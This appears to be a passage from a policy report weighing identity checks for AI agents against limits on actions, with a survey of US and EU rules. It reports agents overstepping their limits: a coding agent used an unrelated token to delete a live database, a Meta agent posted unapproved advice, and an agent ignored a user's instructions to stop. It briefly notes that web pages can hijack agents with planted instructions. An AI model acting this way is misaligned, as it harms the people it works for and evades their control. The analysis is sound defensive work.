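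NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In advises companies to give each run of their own agents a short-lived identity with limited permissions. This would help a company trace and contain its own agents' mistakes, but not identify an outsider's agent. Legally requiring vendors and cloud companies to verify their customers would reach some hostile operators, because many need to rent a model or a machine. Operators who use their own hardware, or rent it in a country without such a rule, could still avoid verification.

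## What identity checks cannot prevent and what they cost

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS was running the agent itself, and the deletion request carried one of the company's own access tokens, so nobody had to trace the agent. Better identification does little to prevent this kind of harm. It also has drawbacks, some of which affect people who have done nothing wrong.

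### A working token in an unrelated file

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the agent then looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy.

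Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company's system received a valid token and ran the command, as it would have for an ordinary deployment script. Knowing that the sender was an AI would have helped only if Railway had stricter rules for agents. Identifying the instance or its operator would have changed nothing, because PocketOS was entitled to delete its own data.

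A narrower permission might have prevented the deletion, but accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have had one. The AI Incident Database states that every token for Railway's command-line tool carried blanket permissions. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but its set-up process didn't make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have failed on the live database. However, PocketOS probably needed this token for its live web domains. Abdelwahab mentions limits on where project tokens work, but not on which actions they allow, so a token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion unless it could only change domains.

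Crane also complained that Railway's system didn't require confirmation. If it had required the sender to type the volume's name, the agent could have typed it. A useful confirmation request would have gone to a person at PocketOS, through a channel the agent didn't control, and made clear that the volume was live.

An undo period would have worked even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might find the token. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. With the same delay for both, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but it could have restored the database itself instead of waiting for Railway, which eventually recovered all the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour period now also covers deletions through the programming interface.

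Railway could also have tied the token to a private key, an identity measure that would have made the copy in the file useless by itself. But the agent was working on a developer's machine and might have found the key there too.

### Bad advice from a known bot

At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Futurism reports that the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

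A Meta spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot. A footer on the post identified it as a bot's answer, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew. The spokesperson also said nobody had mishandled user data. Meta has a reason to blame the employee instead of its agent, but whoever was at fault, the footer did not prevent the mistake.

Meta could have let the agent draft answers but not post them. The engineer would then have seen this answer first, though they might have missed the error. Restricting the agent's access to other systems would not have helped, because a person made the change. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to data access, whoever suggested them, would probably have had a better chance of preventing the exposure. If someone had noticed the exposure, an undo button would have ended it sooner, but could not have erased what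 people had already read.

Verifying who gives an order doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, either. The month before, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, described an OpenClaw agent that nearly emptied her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Nothing in her account suggests that the agent mistook her for someone else. Cutting off such an agent's access to the mailbox is a more reliable way to stop it, because that doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

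### Limiting what any request can do

These cases support limiting what any request can do, whoever sends it, as an alternative to identifying agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, lists a spending cap, a fresh "are you sure?" prompt to the person, a receipt and a way to undo. Loosemore also recommends identity checks, but argues that the limits are what protect a service when software arrives with no evidence of who sent it.

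An airline may often fail to recognise an agent, because one that runs in the traveller's browser or on their phone can send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the traveller would. If the airline's protection depends on recognising agents, it will cover only those that identify themselves.

Limits are also easier to introduce. In their 2025 paper on infrastructure for agents, Chan and colleagues point out that IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, whereas tools for reviewing and reversing actions are useful even if few organisations adopt them. Railway could add its undo period without anyone else's agreement. An undo period also works the same way whether the agent made a mistake, a malicious web page hijacked it or a thief was using its token.

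Limits also have weaknesses. NIST compares frequent confirmation requests to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated sign-in prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. It also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions can ask for the user's password. Undo periods don't suit every service. If an airline let every buyer cancel within 48 hours, it might hold seats for people who never meant to travel. An undo period also cannot unsend a message or take back a customer list that has been shared.

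### Limits must be set for someone

The main objection to this approach is that most limits depend on some form of identity. If the airline caps each purchase at £800, the traveller's two £640 charges would both go through. To catch the second, the airline has to cap the traveller's total spending, which means recognising that both requests come from the same traveller.

More generally, the most that an attacker can take is

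maximum loss = cap per customer × number of customers the attacker can appear to be

A fraudster who can open 200 accounts could spend up to £160,000 under an £800 cap on each account. Lowering the cap to £80 would reduce the possible loss to £16,000, but it would also block every honest customer whose flight costs more than £80. Making it harder to open 200 accounts would reduce the loss without blocking those flights.

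A fresh confirmation has to reach the real traveller. The airline also needs a rule about who may undo a purchase, or a stranger could cancel the traveller's ticket.

An ID also makes revocation more effective. Chan and colleagues note in their 2024 proposal for AI IDs that a service can cancel only the access it granted, but that the company running a malfunctioning agent can shut it down completely if an ID tells services whom to contact.

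However, most of this does not require anyone's legal name. The airline can apply a cap, send a confirmation and cancel a permission if it knows that an account always belongs to the same person, even under a pseudonym. To stop one person opening 200 accounts, it needs evidence that each account belongs to a different person, but it doesn't need to know who those people are. A name matters when someone wants to sue, though a deposit could cover small claims.

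### Harms that each approach covers

The table compares the two approaches. It assumes that the identity check works and that the relying party acts on the result.

| Harm | Identity check | Limits on actions |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger poses as the traveller and buys a ticket | Can prevent it | A cap reduces the loss, and cancelling may recover it |
| An impostor asks an agent for a customer list | Can prevent it | A cap on the number of records reduces it, but undo is no use |
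| A company's own agent deletes its live database | Little help | An undo period can reverse it |
| An employee follows a known bot's bad advice | No help | A second approval might prevent it |
| A web page tricks the agent into buying a £790 ticket on an £800 budget | No help | A fresh confirmation might prevent it |
| One person uses hundreds of accounts, each within its cap | Helps if it reveals the common owner | Little help |
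| A victim wants compensation | Helps if the ID leads to someone who can pay | A receipt is useful evidence |

Some failures, such as the confused deputy, need both, because the system has to know whose limits to apply.

Neither approach helps much when identifiable people make permitted requests in very large numbers. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Residents presumably have a right to object, and a cap of one objection each would not have reduced the total much. These objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting alone, but agents could make filing even easier. The municipality would need more staff or a faster procedure.

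### What identification costs

Chan and colleagues, who proposed agent IDs, warn that websites could record an agent's ID wherever it appears, much as they use cookies to track people now. An agent that works for someone for a long time could reveal a lot about what that person likes. Advertisers could then try to get the agent to recommend their products, and political campaigns could use it to influence the person's vote. Governments could try to impose rules on particular people's agents.

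Giving each session a new ID makes tracking harder. But if IDs also link agents to their creators, anyone who can read those links can trace agents the same way an investigator would.

If the travel company keeps a list of which ID belongs to which customer, a hacker could steal the list, or a government could force the company to hand it over. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues note that activity records could also show attackers which agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents use most. An attacker could then plant malicious instructions on those websites.

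Whoever issues IDs gains power over the people who need them. If most services accepted IDs from only a few issuers, an issuer that withdrew an ID by mistake could shut a person's agent out of all those services. Issuers and services may also want to add information about users, such as signs of possible fraud. Chan and colleagues worry that services would use this information to rank people and wrongly refuse some of them. They compare the problem to software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English.

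People who run their own agents could lose access to services that require an agent ID. Someone running an open-source agent on a home computer has no company to issue one, so they would have to get an ID another way or switch to a company's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would give people a way to get an ID, but the certificate might prove only that the agent is using the same key as before. A bank that wanted to know who was responsible for the agent might reject it.

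An ID can also make people trust an agent too much. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research by Benjamin Edelman, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites probably had more to gain from a seal of approval. Dishonest agent operators would have a similar reason to seek a careless ID issuer.

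Identity checks can also lead people to blame the wrong person. If an attacker copies someone's ID and uses it to send spam, the owner may have to prove that the ID system failed, which few people have the expertise to do. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. People could also lend their IDs to others, or buy something for someone who could not buy it themselves, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors.

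Finally, each new credential has to be managed. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a new list of risks from the Kantara Initiative, an organisation that works on digital identity. These include identities that remain after a company has retired the agent, unused credentials that an attacker can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions stay the same. The token that PocketOS's agent found was a credential that people had stored and forgotten. A company that issues separate credentials to a thousand agents has many more to track, although short expiry times reduce the problem.

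Most of these drawbacks are predictions, because agents with IDs are still rare. Leaks and careless certification are likely, since both have happened often in other systems. It is harder to predict how much tracking would increase, because websites already track people in other ways.

### Holding someone responsible without naming them publicly

Some of the loss of privacy is avoidable because the link between an agent and a legal person, such as a human or a company, doesn't have to be public. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for verifying the legal person and linking them to the agent.

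Suppose the traveller's agent asks questions about hotels on a travel forum. The forum has no need for the traveller's name, but it wants somebody to be responsible if the agent posts spam or defames a hotel. A trusted intermediary could make this possible:

1. The traveller proves their identity to the intermediary, which might be a bank or a login provider.
2. The intermediary signs a credential for the agent. The credential contains a reference number and confirms that a verified person is responsible, but it does not contain a name.
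3. The forum checks the signature and checks that the agent holds the matching private key.
4. If the agent causes harm, the forum sends the reference number and its evidence to the intermediary.
5. If the complaint meets conditions set in advance, such as a court order, the intermediary reveals the name. For less serious complaints, it could pass a message to the traveller and keep the name private.

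Internet service providers already play a similar role when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

If the agent uses the same reference number on every forum, the forums can compare records and track it. Using a different number on each forum prevents this comparison, but then the forums can't warn each other about an abusive agent without the intermediary's help.

The intermediary also becomes an attractive target, because it knows who is behind every number. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name, and on what grounds. Those rules matter to someone like a whistleblower, who may be hiding from a government or an employer with good lawyers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that losing anonymity, or fearing its loss, can endanger people and discourage them from speaking out. They conclude that identity binding won't be appropriate for every use of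 agents.

A more private identity check would prove only that a real person is behind the agent, with no way to trace that person's name. It could help a forum limit each person to one account, but a hotel couldn't use it to find out whom to sue.

### Who should have to identify themselves?

One position is that every agent should have its own identity. NIST recommends this for organisations that want to rely on agents' transactions. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), which summarises responses to a NIST consultation, lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among the supporters. Several of these companies sell products that would benefit from separate agent identities. They don't necessarily want a law requiring every agent to identify itself to every website.

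The best argument for requiring IDs for all agents is that nobody knows in advance which ones will cause harm, and investigators can't add an ID afterwards. But a universal rule is hard to enforce, so it would mostly bind honest operators. A website can't demand an ID from an agent it mistakes for a person. Chan and colleagues add that services which also deal with ordinary software would struggle to require IDs, because ordinary programs don't have them and may look much like agents.

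In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs in settings where agents can have a large effect on the world. Examples include large financial transactions and services that let an agent contact people, such as phone networks, messaging platforms and websites where people do small paid tasks. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. A payment service could also limit how often agents without IDs can make requests. But Chan and colleagues say services should still admit agents without IDs.

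This advice addresses several of the drawbacks above. People who run their own agents would keep some access, and operators would have a reason to adopt IDs. Services could find out whether IDs help before depending on them.

Deciding what counts as high-stakes is hard, though. A fraudster could split a £10,000 payment into twenty payments of £500 to stay below a threshold. A bank might notice, because it knows which account the payments come from, but a service that cannot link the requests would not. The stakes also depend on context. Deleting a storage volume is routine in a test environment and disastrous in a live one, and PocketOS's agent confused the two.

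The third position is to require nothing beyond ordinary access control. Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion is close to this. Abdelwahab recommends narrower and shorter-lived tokens, changes that people can review before they take effect, and undo periods, none of which requires an agent to have an ID. This can work well for Railway because its customers have accounts, so it already knows whom to contact and bill. It works less well when an agent phones or emails a stranger, who has no account system to check it against.

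How much identity checking to require probably depends on how the parties are related. Inside one company, giving every agent its own identity reduces privacy very little, because the company already controls the agents and their records. Between a business and its existing customers, accounts and sensible limits may be enough for most requests. The case for requiring more is strongest when strangers deal with each other and a mistake would be serious. Chan and colleagues propose something close to this.

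### Current rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, federal work on agent identity produces guidelines that companies can choose to follow. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, helps industry develop standards, supports open protocols, and funds or conducts research, including research on agent authentication. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity as of April 2026.

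In its concept paper on agent identity, also from February, NIST asked the public how existing standards could apply to agents. Booth and colleagues propose covering identification, authorization, delegation and logging, as well as tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from. They chose to begin with agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use, and left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase. An airline that wants to check a stranger's agent would therefore have to wait for later work.

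The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST has since widened its plans. The ten design principles it published in October also cover consumer uses. According to Biometric Update, the principles combine identity with limits. Agents should have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations, followed by a practical guide with worked examples. For now, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026.

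A binding European Union rule covers only one question about an agent's identity, which is whether it is an AI. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, with a narrow exception for cases where this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, confirm that the obligations apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's press release (European Commission, 2026) mentions AI agents alongside chatbots.

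Chan and colleagues point out that a person may learn from such a notice that they are dealing with an AI without learning which one. Article 50(1) does not require the provider to disclose which instance the AI is, who runs it or on whose authority it acts. The footer on the Meta agent's post gave the same basic information, and the employee followed the bad advice anyway. A notice is more useful to someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a person.

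The rule also leaves out much of what agents do. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that it applies only when a system communicates directly with a natural person. When the traveller chats with the travel company's agent, the rule applies unless it is already obvious that the agent is an AI. When the payment subagent reaches the airline's automated checkout, it communicates only with software, so it does not have to disclose even that it is an AI.

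Identifying an agent's operator doesn't settle who pays for the harm, either. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, but it does not assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its principal authorised. If the traveller's agent buys two tickets, the traveller, the travel company and the airline would still have to argue over who pays the second £640, even with a perfect record of who sent the agent.
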